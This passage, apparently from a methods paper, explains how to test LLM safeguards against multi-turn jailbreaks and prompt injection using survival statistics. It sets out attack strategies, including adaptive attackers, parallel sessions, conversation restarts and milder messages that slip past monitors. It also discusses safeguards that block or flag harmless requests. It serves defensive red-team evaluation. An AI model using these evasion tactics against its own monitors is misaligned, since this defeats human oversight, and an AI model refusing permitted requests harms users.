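Developers publish their defences, so real attackers often know about a safeguard before they begin and can look for ways round it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads).

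The usual way of testing a new defence favours it, because most attacks available at its release were developed against systems without it and so suit the undefended arm better. The tester can correct this by telling the attacker what the defence is and letting it practise on requests that aren't used in the test. The attack method should then stay fixed during the test, although the attacker can still adapt its messages.

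Li and colleagues raise this objection to the evidence for MAGE, a rival safeguard that monitors agents. Its developers reported that MAGE made STAC attacks succeed much less often, but they tested it by replaying recorded attacks. Nobody had tested it against an attacker that could make new plans with the safeguard in place.

However, giving the attacker more information doesn't always produce a better attack. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave their attacker the exact wording of each defence prompt and told it to get past the defence. Its success rate by the third turn fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, including a drop from 86.7% to 79.5% against the reasoning prompt. The transcripts suggest that the informed attacker stopped letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, which had been its most effective approach, and tried to argue its way past the defence instead.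 This gave the agent new reasons to refuse. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues claim that the informed attacker "erodes every prompt-based defense", but their own figures contradict this.

A competent attacker that knows the wording should do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can always ignore the information. The fall to 79.5% therefore shows that this attacker used the information badly. The better estimate is 86.7% for someone deciding whether to rely on the reasoning prompt.

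The attacker's instructions can even decide whether a safeguard seems to help or harm. Jain and colleagues tested what happens when the defending model remembers earlier rounds. They told the attacker either that each round was a new session or that all the rounds were one conversation, and tried both instructions on both versions of the system:

| What the attacker was told | System without memory | System with memory |
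|---|---|---|
| Each round is a new session | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| All rounds are one conversation | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

In the top row, memory cuts the success rate by nearly half. In the bottom row, it raises the rate fourfold, but the difference is only two successes against eight and could be chance. Each row gives the attacker the same instructions in both arms, as a fair design seems to require, but those instructions are false for one of the two systems.

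If the attacker had true instructions in each arm, we would compare 57% with 15%, the figures on the diagonal. That would overstate the benefit of memory, because the attacker did about twice as well against the system with memory when its instructions were wrong. The most important comparison is between the strongest attack on each system, here 57% against 31%, so memory still helps, but less than the diagonal suggests.

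"The same attacker" should therefore mean the same resources and the same freedom to choose, rather than the same script. A tester can try several versions of the attack on practice requests, pick the best one for each arm, and then run only those in the real test. Choosing the best version from the real results would favor versions that did well by chance, and the error would be larger in the arm with more versions to choose from.

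Using more than one attacker model also helps. In the main test of *Adaptive Adversaries*, the best single attacker found 15 distinct inputs that beat Claude Opus 4.6, and all three attackers together found 25. The three attackers together used three times as many runs, so a single attacker with more runs would probably have achieved some of that gain.

### When the attacker model refuses

A live attacker can spoil a test by refusing to write the attack messages. Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to attack another copy of itself. The attacker's instructions described it as a researcher testing medical AI safety, but it still refused to write 8% of the messages at turn 2, 32% at turn 3 and 54% at turn 4. The program didn't check for refusals, so it sent each one to the chatbot as though a patient had written it, and the judge scored the chatbot's reply like any other.

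The recorded unsafe rates were 49.4% at turn 2, 27.7% at turn 3 and 33.7% at turn 4, but they include replies to messages in which the attacker refused to attack. Only 46% of the messages at turn 4 were real attacks. If every reply to a refusal was safe, the real attacks produced unsafe replies about 54% of the time at turn 2, 41% at turn 3 and 73% at turn 4 (33.7/46.1). On those figures, the chatbot did better at turn 3 but was weakest at turn 4, whereas the recorded rates suggest that it recovered after turn 2. The adjusted figures aren't reliable estimates either, because the attacker may have refused in the conversations where an attack was most or least likely to work. Sheoran and Hao treat only turn 2 as valid.

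Refusals by the attacker model distort the comparison most when they are more common in one arm than in the other. For instance, a safeguard might make the system explain exactly why a request is dangerous, and the attacker model might refuse to continue after reading the explanation. The safeguard would then get credit for ending a run that a human attacker would have continued. The tester should therefore count the attacker's refusals at each turn in each arm. GPT-4o-mini, the other attacker in the study, didn't refuse once in 1,398 messages.

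### The cost to ordinary users

A system that refuses everything has a perfect time to compromise, because every run reaches the horizon, but no measure of T reflects that the system is useless.

Less extreme safeguards can benefit from the same flaw. If an undefended system has a constant hazard of 30% per turn, adding a filter that blocks half of all messages at random lowers the hazard to 15% and doubles the average time to compromise, from 3.3 turns to 6.7. The filter does this without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, and it also doubles the number of messages that an ordinary user has to send.

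A useful safeguard has to slow attackers more than it slows everyone else. One way to check is to measure harmless tasks in turns too, counting how many it takes for the user to get what they asked for. If a safeguard triples the time to compromise but adds 10% to the time for harmless tasks, it clearly outperforms the random filter.

The harmless tasks need to be run with the same model version, instructions, filter thresholds and memory as the attacks. Otherwise a developer could measure safety with a strict filter and usefulness with a lenient one, and publish two good results that no single system can achieve.

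*Helpful to a Fault* comes close to this for the three safeguards on Qwen3-Next mentioned earlier, because it also tested them on harmless tasks from the same collection. The table shows how much each one changed the agent's graded task score:

| Safeguard | Harmful tasks, English | Harmful tasks, seven languages | Harmless tasks, English | Harmless tasks, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | −38.9% | −37.3% | −5.7% | −5.8% |
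| OpenAI's moderation service | −12.5% | −10.0% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Meta's prompt classifier | −3.8% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −0.2% |

The reminder has a far larger effect than either filter. In English, the 95% confidence interval for its effect is 32% to 46% on harmful tasks and 2% to 9% on harmless ones, so the benefit is clearly larger than the drawback. The trade-off is less favourable on GPT-5.1, where the reminder reduced the score by 13.8% on harmful tasks and 2.7% on harmless ones. *Helpful to a Fault* left out Llama Guard, another classifier from Meta, because it rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in an early trial.

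The paper draws discovery curves for undefended agents but reports only these changes in the graded score for the safeguards, so the results don't show whether the safeguards lengthen time to compromise. The same change in score could result if the reminder stopped some attacks completely, made the attacker try more strategies, or left the agent doing part of each task. The harmful tasks ran over many turns, but the harmless ones were single prompts, so the results don't cover false refusals in long harmless conversations. These may be more common than in short conversations, because the reminder tells the agent to look for illegal plans in the whole conversation.

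The medical chatbot study has a similar gap. Sheoran and Hao put a classifier in front of GPT-4.1-mini to sort each message into one of five kinds of medical risk or mark it as harmless. If it finds a risk, it adds a safety tag to the message, naming the risk and telling the chatbot how to behave. Under attack by GPT-4o-mini, the tags reduced the share of unsafe replies at every turn:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
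|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| With tags | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

These are the shares of replies that were unsafe at each turn, regardless of earlier turns, so they aren't points on a discovery curve. By turn 4 the classifier identified the right category in 48.5% of cases and missed the risk completely in only 1.5%. When it was wrong, it usually mistook one risk for another and still triggered a tag, which probably explains why the tags kept working.

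The main drawback is false alarms. This classifier, which also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. A version using Claude Sonnet flagged 16 and missed fewer real risks, but the study didn't test its effect on the chatbot's replies. If false alarms were independent, a harmless conversation of five messages would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm with the first classifier and 58% with the second.

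Sheoran and Hao conclude that nearly half of safe patient questions would trigger a false alarm in use. That estimate is probably too high, because their harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set written to resemble unsafe requests. A patient may also get a good answer to a tagged message. To measure how the classifier affects answers to harmless questions, a tester would have to send such questions to the chatbot with the classifier running and judge the answers.

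Good safeguards needn't make a model less useful. Jain and colleagues also organised a competition in which teams built defences around one small open model. Attack success rates against these defences ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%. In a separate test of harmless tasks, the median team passed 96.6% at the first attempt, and there was almost no correlation between a defence's safety and its usefulness.

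However, it isn't clear from the records that each team used the same version of its defence in both tests. The team with the lowest attack success rate, 5.7%, had only 438 scored runs, about half as many as most teams, because the analysis leaves out runs in which the defence crashed or timed out. The rate would be about 3% if those runs counted as survivals and about 53% if they counted as compromises. Yet the same team passed 97% of its harmless tasks at the first attempt, which a defence that crashed or timed out half the time couldn't have done. Something must have changed between the two tests, so the team's two scores don't come from one working system.

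The paragraph about contradictory additions was also tested on harmless tasks, in the same configuration as the attacks. The judge rated 22 of 30 answers helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but with so few answers, the test could have missed a drop of nearly 20 percentage points. The harmless tasks most at risk are those with a genuine late correction, such as writing minutes of a meeting in which someone changes a figure they gave earlier, because a model that follows the paragraph will keep the wrong figure.

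## Testing whether the two curves differ

In the running example, eight of ten undefended runs broke, but only three of ten defended ones did. With so few runs, chance alone could produce a gap like that. A statistical test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the safeguard made no difference. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

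### Three ways to compare the arms

At each turn, the log-rank test compares the number of breaks in each arm with the number expected if the safeguard had no effect. At turn 4, five undefended and seven defended runs are still going, and one of these twelve runs breaks. If the safeguard had no effect, the probability that the broken run was undefended would be 5/12, or 0.42.

| Turn | At risk, undefended | At risk, defended | Breaks, both arms | Expected undefended breaks | Actual undefended breaks |
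|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Total | | | 11 | 4.98 | 8 |

The undefended arm had three more breaks than expected, which gives a suggestive but not conclusive p-value of 0.054. The test assumes runs are independent and makes the same assumption about censored runs as the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It works for curves of any shape but is best at detecting a safeguard that lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every turn.

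The Cox model estimates that proportion, called the hazard ratio and written θ:

$$h_{\text{defended}}(t) = \theta \, h_{\text{undefended}}(t)$$

The undefended hazard can vary freely from turn to turn, but θ must stay constant, which is the proportional-hazards assumption. For the running example, the estimate of θ is about 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to just over 1. Dividing compromises by turns played, as in the section on normalising, gives a ratio of 0.23 from the same runs. The Cox model compares runs only with others at the same turn, whereas the simpler rate also counts the defended arm's many safe turns at the end, when few undefended runs remained for comparison.

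The assumption of a constant hazard ratio looks doubtful here, since both hazards are 10% at turn 1 and the defended hazard is zero after turn 3. But three breaks of the defended system are too few to distinguish a changing ratio from chance.

A logistic regression on turn-by-turn data estimates an odds ratio rather than a hazard ratio. The two are almost equal when hazards are small. But when a safeguard cuts the hazard from 50% to 20%, the hazard ratio is 0.40 and the odds ratio is 0.25, so the tester has to state which one the software produced.

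The difference in restricted means is 7.6 − 4.7 = 2.9 turns, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.3. This measure does not assume proportional hazards, and it is expressed in turns, which a developer can use directly. The tester only has to fix the horizon in advance.

### When the curves cross

Take the two safeguards from the section on normalising. Safeguard A permanently blocks half of all requests, and the rest succeed at turn 1. Safeguard B gives every request a hazard of 10% per turn. B's survival curve starts above A's and drops below it at turn 7. With 100 runs for each, and assuming that the numbers come out exactly as expected, the results are:

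| Horizon | A's breaks, minus the number expected by the log-rank test | Restricted mean, A | Restricted mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +13.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | +0.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 15 | −13.4 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 20 | −19.7 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

At eight turns, the log-rank test shows no difference (p = 0.97) because A has more breaks early and fewer later, and these differences cancel out. A Cox model would give a hazard ratio near 1 because it would average a ratio of 5 at turn 1 with a ratio of zero at every later turn. The restricted means, however, differ by 1.2 turns at this horizon (p = 0.006). At 15 turns, the restricted means are level, but the log-rank test shows a clear difference in A's favour.

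A high p-value is not evidence that two curves are the same. Some versions of the log-rank test give more weight to early or late turns, but a tester who chooses the weights after seeing the curves can make either safeguard look better. If the curves seem likely to cross, it is better to choose one or two turns that matter in practice before seeing the data, and compare the survival probabilities at those turns.

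### Matching runs by request

The tests so far treat the two arms as unrelated samples. In most safety tests, though, both arms face the same requests, and so do different models in a single study. Topol, for instance, sent the same 60 prompts to all three models. Some requests are much harder than others, and comparing the arms request by request removes that source of noise.

Suppose again that the three requests that broke with the safeguard broke at the same turns without it. Five others broke only without it, and two never broke. The average gain is still 2.9 turns, but matching narrows the confidence interval to between 0.5 and 5.3 turns.

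Stratifying the log-rank test by request means calculating the expected breaks separately for each request and then adding them up. With one run per arm, this reduces to counting which arm broke first. The undefended arm broke first five times and the defended arm never. The usual formula gives p = 0.025, but it is unreliable for so few pairs. The exact p-value is the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way, which is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. Five pairs can never give a p-value below 0.05, however large the delays, so the tester needs at least six.

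With several runs per request, the tester can resample whole requests:

1. Draw requests at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each request drawn, take all its runs from both arms.
3. Calculate the difference in restricted means.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

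Drawing individual runs instead would treat ten runs of one request as if they were ten requests. In the extreme case, the tester replays the same attack against a system at its most predictable settings, and the system answers identically every time. If the tester ran the ten-request example ten times in this way, the log-rank p-value would fall from 0.054 to less than one in a billion, even though the extra runs add no information.

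Real runs vary more than that, but runs on the same request still give partly redundant information. Suppose a test uses 20 requests with ten random seeds each, and differences between requests account for half of the variation in whether a run breaks. For estimating an attack success rate (ASR), the 200 runs then give about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent runs. A matched comparison of two arms loses less information, because the difficulty of each request largely cancels out. Adding requests is still usually more useful than adding seeds, because only new requests can show whether the safeguard works beyond the original 20.

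The 20 runs in the example produce 123 rows of turn-by-turn data. A hazard regression can use them all, because each row describes the chance of breaking given survival so far. But the rows still come from only ten requests, and counting every reply as a separate trial of the system's safety would be wrong, because a reply depends on the conversation before it, and a system that has complied once may keep complying.

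### Whether risk stays steady over turns

Many calculations are easy if the hazard is constant, but the evidence is against assuming that it is. The studies disagree about whether risk rises or falls, partly because they measure different things.

The hazard fell in the small test by Owiredu-Ashley, which ran one conversation for each combination of five harmful objectives and three models. Three conversations broke at turn 1 and one at turn 2, and none of the other 11 broke in the next eight turns. If the hazard were constant, three or more of the four breaks would come at turn 1 only about 1% of the time. The test is too small to rule out later compromises, since no breaks among 11 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

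The unbroken conversations didn't show gradual erosion either. Their scores varied in the early turns and then settled at 1 or 2 out of 5, meaning refusals. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have recognised the attack and become more resistant. The same 11 conversations were present throughout, so the decline can't come from weaker ones dropping out. But the attacker may have got worse. In earlier trials of up to 30 turns, the attacking model gradually drifted from its objective and ended up thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". A ten-turn limit and an instruction to stay on task were meant to prevent this, but nobody measured how well they worked.

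A much larger set of attacks also succeeded mostly at the start. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP, an automated attack that refines its message in steps, succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. Even with a constant hazard, the number of first successes goes down at each step because fewer attacks are left, so these counts alone don't show that the hazard fell. Calculating the hazard requires the number of attacks still running at each step.

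Risk appears to rise in the later turns of *SafeDialBench*, a collection of 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns in Chinese and English. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on it, and a judge model scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. They show turn-by-turn scores for one of the seven types of attack, which relies on false reasoning. These scores fluctuate over the first three turns and fall markedly after turn 4, most of all on ethics and aggression.

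These scores don't give a hazard either. Each average includes dialogues in which the model has already failed, so it can fall without any new failures. The dialogues are also replays, in which human annotators wrote the user's side while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM answered, and the model under test continues from that history. By turn 5 it is responding to a history with four replies from another model, some of which may be unsafe. The annotators could also stop once an attack had clearly worked or failed, so the dialogues that reach turn 7 may differ from those that end at turn 3. Cao and colleagues show that prepared dialogues of this type get harder to handle safely as they go on, but the hazard from a live attacker could change differently from turn to turn.

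The pattern was different again in Sheoran and Hao's medical chatbot test, where the share of unsafe replies more than doubled between turns 1 and 2 and then stayed level.

The largest data set, from *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), covers 36,951 turns from nine models and records wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Each conversation starts with an academic question that the model has answered correctly. A simulated user then pushes back up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert, and the first wrong answer counts as the failure. A model that gives in to pressure over a chemistry question won't necessarily give in to a request for a weapon, so the study's methods are more useful here than its numbers.

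Li and colleagues used Cox models to relate the hazard to "drift", a measure of how much the meaning of the messages changes. A large change from one message to the next raised the hazard sharply, with a ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. They then tested whether such ratios stay constant over turns. Whenever a conversation fails, the test compares its features with the average that the Cox model expects among the conversations still at risk. If the gap shows a trend over time, the ratio isn't constant. The p-values for two versions of the model were:

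| Feature | Simpler model | Model with separate drift effects for each AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the previous message | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Distance from the conversation so far | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Total change so far | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Separate drift effects for each AI system | – | 0.003 |
| Message length | 0.234 | 0.187 |

The effect of a sudden change therefore seems to grow or shrink as the conversation goes on, and a single hazard ratio only gives its average. Li and colleagues also conclude that the risk of failure itself is non-constant, but the table can't show that because a Cox model allows the underlying hazard to take any shape. The hazard could be steady while the effect of drift changes, or rise steeply while every ratio stays constant.

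They prefer accelerated failure time models, in which a feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure by some factor. These had roughly half the prediction error of the Cox models, but one of them has an error of exactly 0.000 at turn 8, which suggests that information about the outcome leaked into the calculation. These models use drift totals for whole conversations, and a conversation that survives longer has more time to accumulate drift. That could also explain the surprising finding that total drift protects an AI model. Elsewhere, however, the conversations with the highest total drift form the high-risk group, with a median survival of about four turns instead of nearly eight.

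The number 36,951 also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the nine models answered the same 700 questions. The analysis accounts for similarity between turns in the same conversation but not between the nine conversations about the same question, so its p-values are probably somewhat too small.

### Easy requests break first

In Topol's test, the hazard probably fell because the easy prompts succeeded first. The same effect can distort a comparison between two arms. Suppose that half the requests have a constant hazard of 0.5 per turn and half have 0.05, and that a safeguard lowers these to 0.2 and 0.02. It cuts the hazard of every request by 60% at every turn, so its true hazard ratio is always 0.40. Now pool the requests:

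| Turn | Hazard, undefended | Hazard, defended | Ratio | Easy requests still at risk, undefended | Easy requests still at risk, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 11.0% | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.62 | 22% | 40% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 7.5% | 0.92 | 7% | 31% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1.00 | 1% | 19% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.47 | 0% | 2% |

(The last two columns give the easy requests as a share of all runs still unbroken when the turn begins.)

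The safeguard never weakens, but by turn 8 it seems to have stopped working. The undefended arm loses its easy requests almost at once, so nearly all the requests left in it are hard. The defended arm loses its easy requests more slowly because of the safeguard, so many are still there to break in later turns. The table thus compares hard requests without the safeguard to a mixture of hard and easy ones with it. The ratio rises slightly above 1 at turns 6 and 7, and moves back towards 0.40 only when the defended arm has run out of easy requests too.

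A single hazard ratio for the whole test depends on when the test stops. With the simplest treatment of runs that break on the same turn, a Cox model fitted to a very large sample would give a ratio of about 0.47 if the test stopped after three turns and 0.61 if it stopped after ten. The restricted mean doesn't have this problem. Over ten turns, the safeguard adds 2.5 turns to the mean for easy requests and 1.1 for hard ones, and the pooled difference is exactly the average of the two, 1.8 turns.

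Something similar probably happened in the STAC test, where the benefit of the reasoning prompt faded over three live turns. The success rates imply hazards of 87%, 40% and 12% at successive turns without the prompt, and 59%, 53% and 32% with it. The hazard ratio rose from 0.67 to 1.3 and then to more than 2. The later ratios make the prompt look as though it helped the attacker because they compare different groups of cases. Only about 61 of the 483 undefended cases survived the first turn, compared with about 200 defended ones, and at least 139 of those 200 had broken at the first turn without the prompt.

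Stratifying by request solves the problem if there are enough runs. The hazard ratio is 0.40 at every turn in both the easy half and the hard half. A tester who can't do many runs per request can group requests by difficulty instead, preferably sorting them with separate undefended runs. If the same runs both sort the requests and measure the safeguard, a request that broke early by chance will count as easy, and its next results will look like an improvement.

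Repeated runs also show whether the requests differ in difficulty. With one run per request, the falling undefended hazard in the table could come from mixed difficulty or from a system that becomes more careful over time. Running each request 20 times distinguishes the two explanations. If difficulty is mixed, the same requests repeatedly break early. If the system becomes more careful, every request has the same early risk, and the ones that break early change from one repeat to the next.

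A third option is to model the variation. One model assumes that a share π of requests never breaks:

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_0(t)$$

Here S₀(t) is the survival curve of the requests that can break. This model is useful because it separates two effects of a safeguard, raising the share of requests that never break and delaying when the rest break. In the running example, the defended curve is flat at 0.7 from turn 3 on, so π would be about 0.7.

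The weakness is that "never" only means "not within the horizon". Of the defended hard requests in the example above, with a hazard of 2% per turn, 82% survive ten turns but only 13% survive 100. A model fitted to a ten-turn test would count many of them as never breaking. Models that let difficulty vary continuously, such as the beta distribution in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models*, avoid this sharp division, but they also rely on an assumed shape beyond the last turn tested.

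The pattern also appears outside conversations. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) find in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the attack success rate grows slowly with repeated samples, following a power law, but exponentially if the attacker adds an injected prompt. If the tries were independent and the requests equally hard, the share of requests still unbroken would shrink exponentially from the start. A mixture of difficulties can produce the slower growth, though other mechanisms could as well.

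### How many runs a test needs

What determines the power of a log-rank test or a Cox model is the number of breaks, not the number of runs. For two arms of equal size, a standard formula for the total number of breaks is

$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln\theta)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs then depends on how often they break:

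| True hazard ratio | Breaks needed, both arms together | Runs per arm if 55% of runs break | Runs per arm if 5% of runs break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 20 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 60 | 660 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 573 | 6,300 |

The running example has 11 breaks, half of what it would need to detect even a hazard ratio of 0.3. The formula assumes proportional hazards and independent runs, so a test that runs many seeds on each request needs more breaks than the formula gives. Well-protected systems take the most runs to compare, because most of their runs end without a break. A stronger attacker or a longer horizon can help more than extra runs, provided the test still resembles the threat the developer is worried about.

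Sometimes a system never breaks at all. An ASR of 0% is then the correct observed rate but a poor description of what the tester knows. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no compromise in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With ten clean runs, the upper bound on the true ASR is 26%. With 100 it is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. These bounds also require the runs to be independent. If the 100 clean runs are 20 requests repeated five times each, and each request either always breaks the system or never does, the bound is 14% instead of 3%. Each bound applies only to the attacker and horizon tested, and to similar requests.

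Having no breaks in the defended arm doesn't prove that the safeguard did anything. Suppose three of 100 undefended runs break and no defended ones do. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four even if the safeguard were useless. When one arm has no breaks, a Cox model estimates a hazard ratio of zero or infinity, and its usual confidence interval is worthless. The log-rank test and a comparison of the two success rates still work. If no runs break in either arm, the attack was too weak to compare them.

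### Spending a limited budget of turns

Long runs against a strong system use up most of a budget without producing a compromise, so it matters which runs the tester allows to continue. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) addresses how to divide a budget between multi-turn tests as they run. *How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) builds on that paper and also counts time as the number of interactions until an event, but the event is an agent completing its task. Its authors therefore want an upper bound on the time, whereas a safety tester wants a lower one, such as "90% of requests will hold for at least this many turns".

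Suppose a tester has 100 requests and a budget of 500 turns, and a prediction model suggests a lower bound of 20 turns for each request. If the tester divides the budget evenly and stops every run at turn 5, the results won't show how many of the surviving runs would have reached turn 20.

Davidov and colleagues, who bounded the number of replies before an unsafe one, describe a naive alternative that draws a random stopping point for each request, independently of its content. If the stopping points in the example follow a geometric distribution with a mean of five turns, only 1.4% of runs have a stopping point of 20 turns or more. One or two requests would then have to represent all 100, each counting as about 69 requests, so the estimate would vary widely.

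A better plan for the same budget is to pick 25 of the 100 requests at random and run each for up to 20 turns. Each one then counts as four, so if two of the 25 break before turn 20, we estimate that the bound fails for 8 of the 100. This estimate is correct on average because the requests were chosen at random. Multiplying by four would not give a valid estimate if someone had picked the 25 most interesting requests. Runs that break early also leave unused turns for later requests.

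Maor Lotan and colleagues add a refinement. For tasks that don't run, their method fills in the model's own predicted chance that the bound is wrong, and it makes an opposite adjustment for the tasks that do run. The adjustments cancel on average even if the predictions are bad, and good predictions make the estimate less noisy. After each task, the method makes later bounds more cautious if misses are too frequent and tighter if they are rare. In tests on software engineering, retrieval and instruction following, this kept the share of correct bounds close to the target, while a simpler calibrated method gave bounds so cautious that they were much less informative.

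The guarantee is an average over all the tasks, so it can hold while the bounds fail badly for one category of request. It also assumes a reliable judge, which is a strong assumption for harmful replies. If the bound is 4 turns without the safeguard and 9 with it, those two numbers alone don't test the safeguard, because each has its own error. The tester still needs matched runs to estimate the difference. The same random draw can be used both to set the bounds and to estimate the difference if the requests chosen for long runs are the same in both arms.

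## What a longer time to compromise is worth

One safeguard in the section on normalising lowered the hazard from 0.3 to 0.1 per turn, which raised the average time to compromise from 3.3 turns to 10. The extra turns protect people only if something stops the attacker during that time.

If an attacker can keep sending messages indefinitely and nobody is watching, a safeguard that lowers the hazard without eliminating it only delays the compromise and raises its cost. With a constant hazard *h*, the system's chance of surviving *t* turns is (1 − *h*)<sup>t</sup>, which shrinks towards zero unless *h* is exactly zero. Without the safeguard, at a hazard of 0.3, 99% of attacks succeed within 13 turns. With it, at a hazard of 0.1, 99% succeed within 44. If a message costs one cent, the average attack costs 3.3 cents without the safeguard and 10 cents with it. An average cost of $1,000 would require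 a hazard of one in 100,000.

Some requests may have a hazard very close to zero, though. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of a set of unchanged requests and measured a 50% success rate with a judge model. If one success in 100 was enough to count, half the requests failed on all 100 tries. If every request had a hazard of 5% per try, fewer than one in 100 would have failed every time. The result also depends on the judge, since the success rate was 100% with a cruder one that matches keywords.

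### A race against detection

Now add a monitor that detects the attack with probability *d* at each turn and ends it, and write *p* for the hazard of compromise. If the two are independent, neither happens at a given turn with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the race then continues from the same position. The attacker's chance of winning, *W*, is therefore

$$W = p + (1-p)(1-d)W$$

which gives

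$$W = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)} = \frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

If a monitor has a 0.2 chance of detecting the attack on each turn, the attacker wins 0.3/0.44 = 68% of the time without the safeguard and 0.1/0.28 = 36% with it. The safeguard prevents nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, although it would prevent none without the monitor.

The formula counts a tie as a compromise, which is right if the monitor checks a reply after the attacker already has it. If the monitor can block the reply, a tie counts as a successful defense, and the attacker's chances fall to 55% and 29%.

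| Hazard of compromise | Chance of detection | Average T with no monitor | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 34% |

In the third row, the safeguard triples the time to compromise, but attackers win as often as they did without it because it pushes them towards milder messages that the monitor notices less often. In the last row, everything happens ten times more slowly than in the second row, but the result hardly changes. The attacker's chance of winning depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, and T measures only one of them.

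The formula's weak point is its assumption that compromise and detection are independent. A message blatant enough to compromise the system may also alert the monitor. With *p* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.2, if every compromise triggers a detection on the same turn, the attacker wins 50% of the time when ties count as compromises and never wins when the monitor blocks the reply. If compromise and detection never happen on the same turn, the attacker wins 33% of the time under either rule.

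Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose half of them never trigger the monitor and the other half trigger it with probability 0.4 per turn, which keeps the first-turn average at 0.2. The careful attackers always succeed eventually and the careless ones succeed 22% of the time, so the overall success rate is 61%, compared with 36% if every attacker triggered the monitor with probability 0.2. Testing a monitor only against careless attackers would therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

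### Parallel sessions and restarts

An attacker can run many conversations at once. If ten independent sessions each have a hazard of 0.1 per turn, they all survive a turn with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.35. At least one breaks with probability 0.65, so the first compromise takes 1/0.65, or about 1.5, turns on average, compared with 10 turns for a single session. The attacker sends about 15 messages instead of 10, which is little extra work for an automated attack.

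With the monitor running, the attacker's chance of success across ten sessions depends on whether the monitor links them. If each detection closes only one session, the chance that at least one of the ten beats the monitor is 99%. If any detection closes all ten and blocks their replies for that turn, the chance falls to 7%, but if the replies get out before the sessions close, it is 68%. The rule for ties, where a success and a detection fall on the same turn, therefore matters much more with ten sessions than with one.

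Restarting can be just as effective. Suppose the undefended system has a hazard of 0.1 at turn 1, 0.3 at turn 2 and 0.2 from then on. A safeguard leaves the first three turns alone but makes the system suspicious of long conversations, with a hazard of only 0.02 from turn 4. In a ten-turn test, it lowers the attack success rate from 89% to 56%. An attacker who abandons every conversation after turn *r* and opens a new one needs, on average, the restricted mean up to turn *r* divided by the success rate at turn *r*:

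| Attacker restarts after | Average total turns, undefended | Average total turns, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Turn 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Turn 5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Turn 10 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Never | 5.1 | 27.7 |

The safeguard makes compromise take more than five times as long for an attacker who never gives up on a conversation, but it adds no time for one who restarts after turn 3.

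The general rule comes from computer science research on randomised search programs, which can get stuck in the same way. Lorenz (2017) explains in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* that restarting helps if at some point the expected remaining time exceeds the expected time of a fresh start. With a constant hazard the two are always equal, so restarts make no difference. By Lorenz's quick test, restarts help if the median time is less than half the mean. The defended system above meets this condition, with a median of 4 turns and a mean of 27.7.

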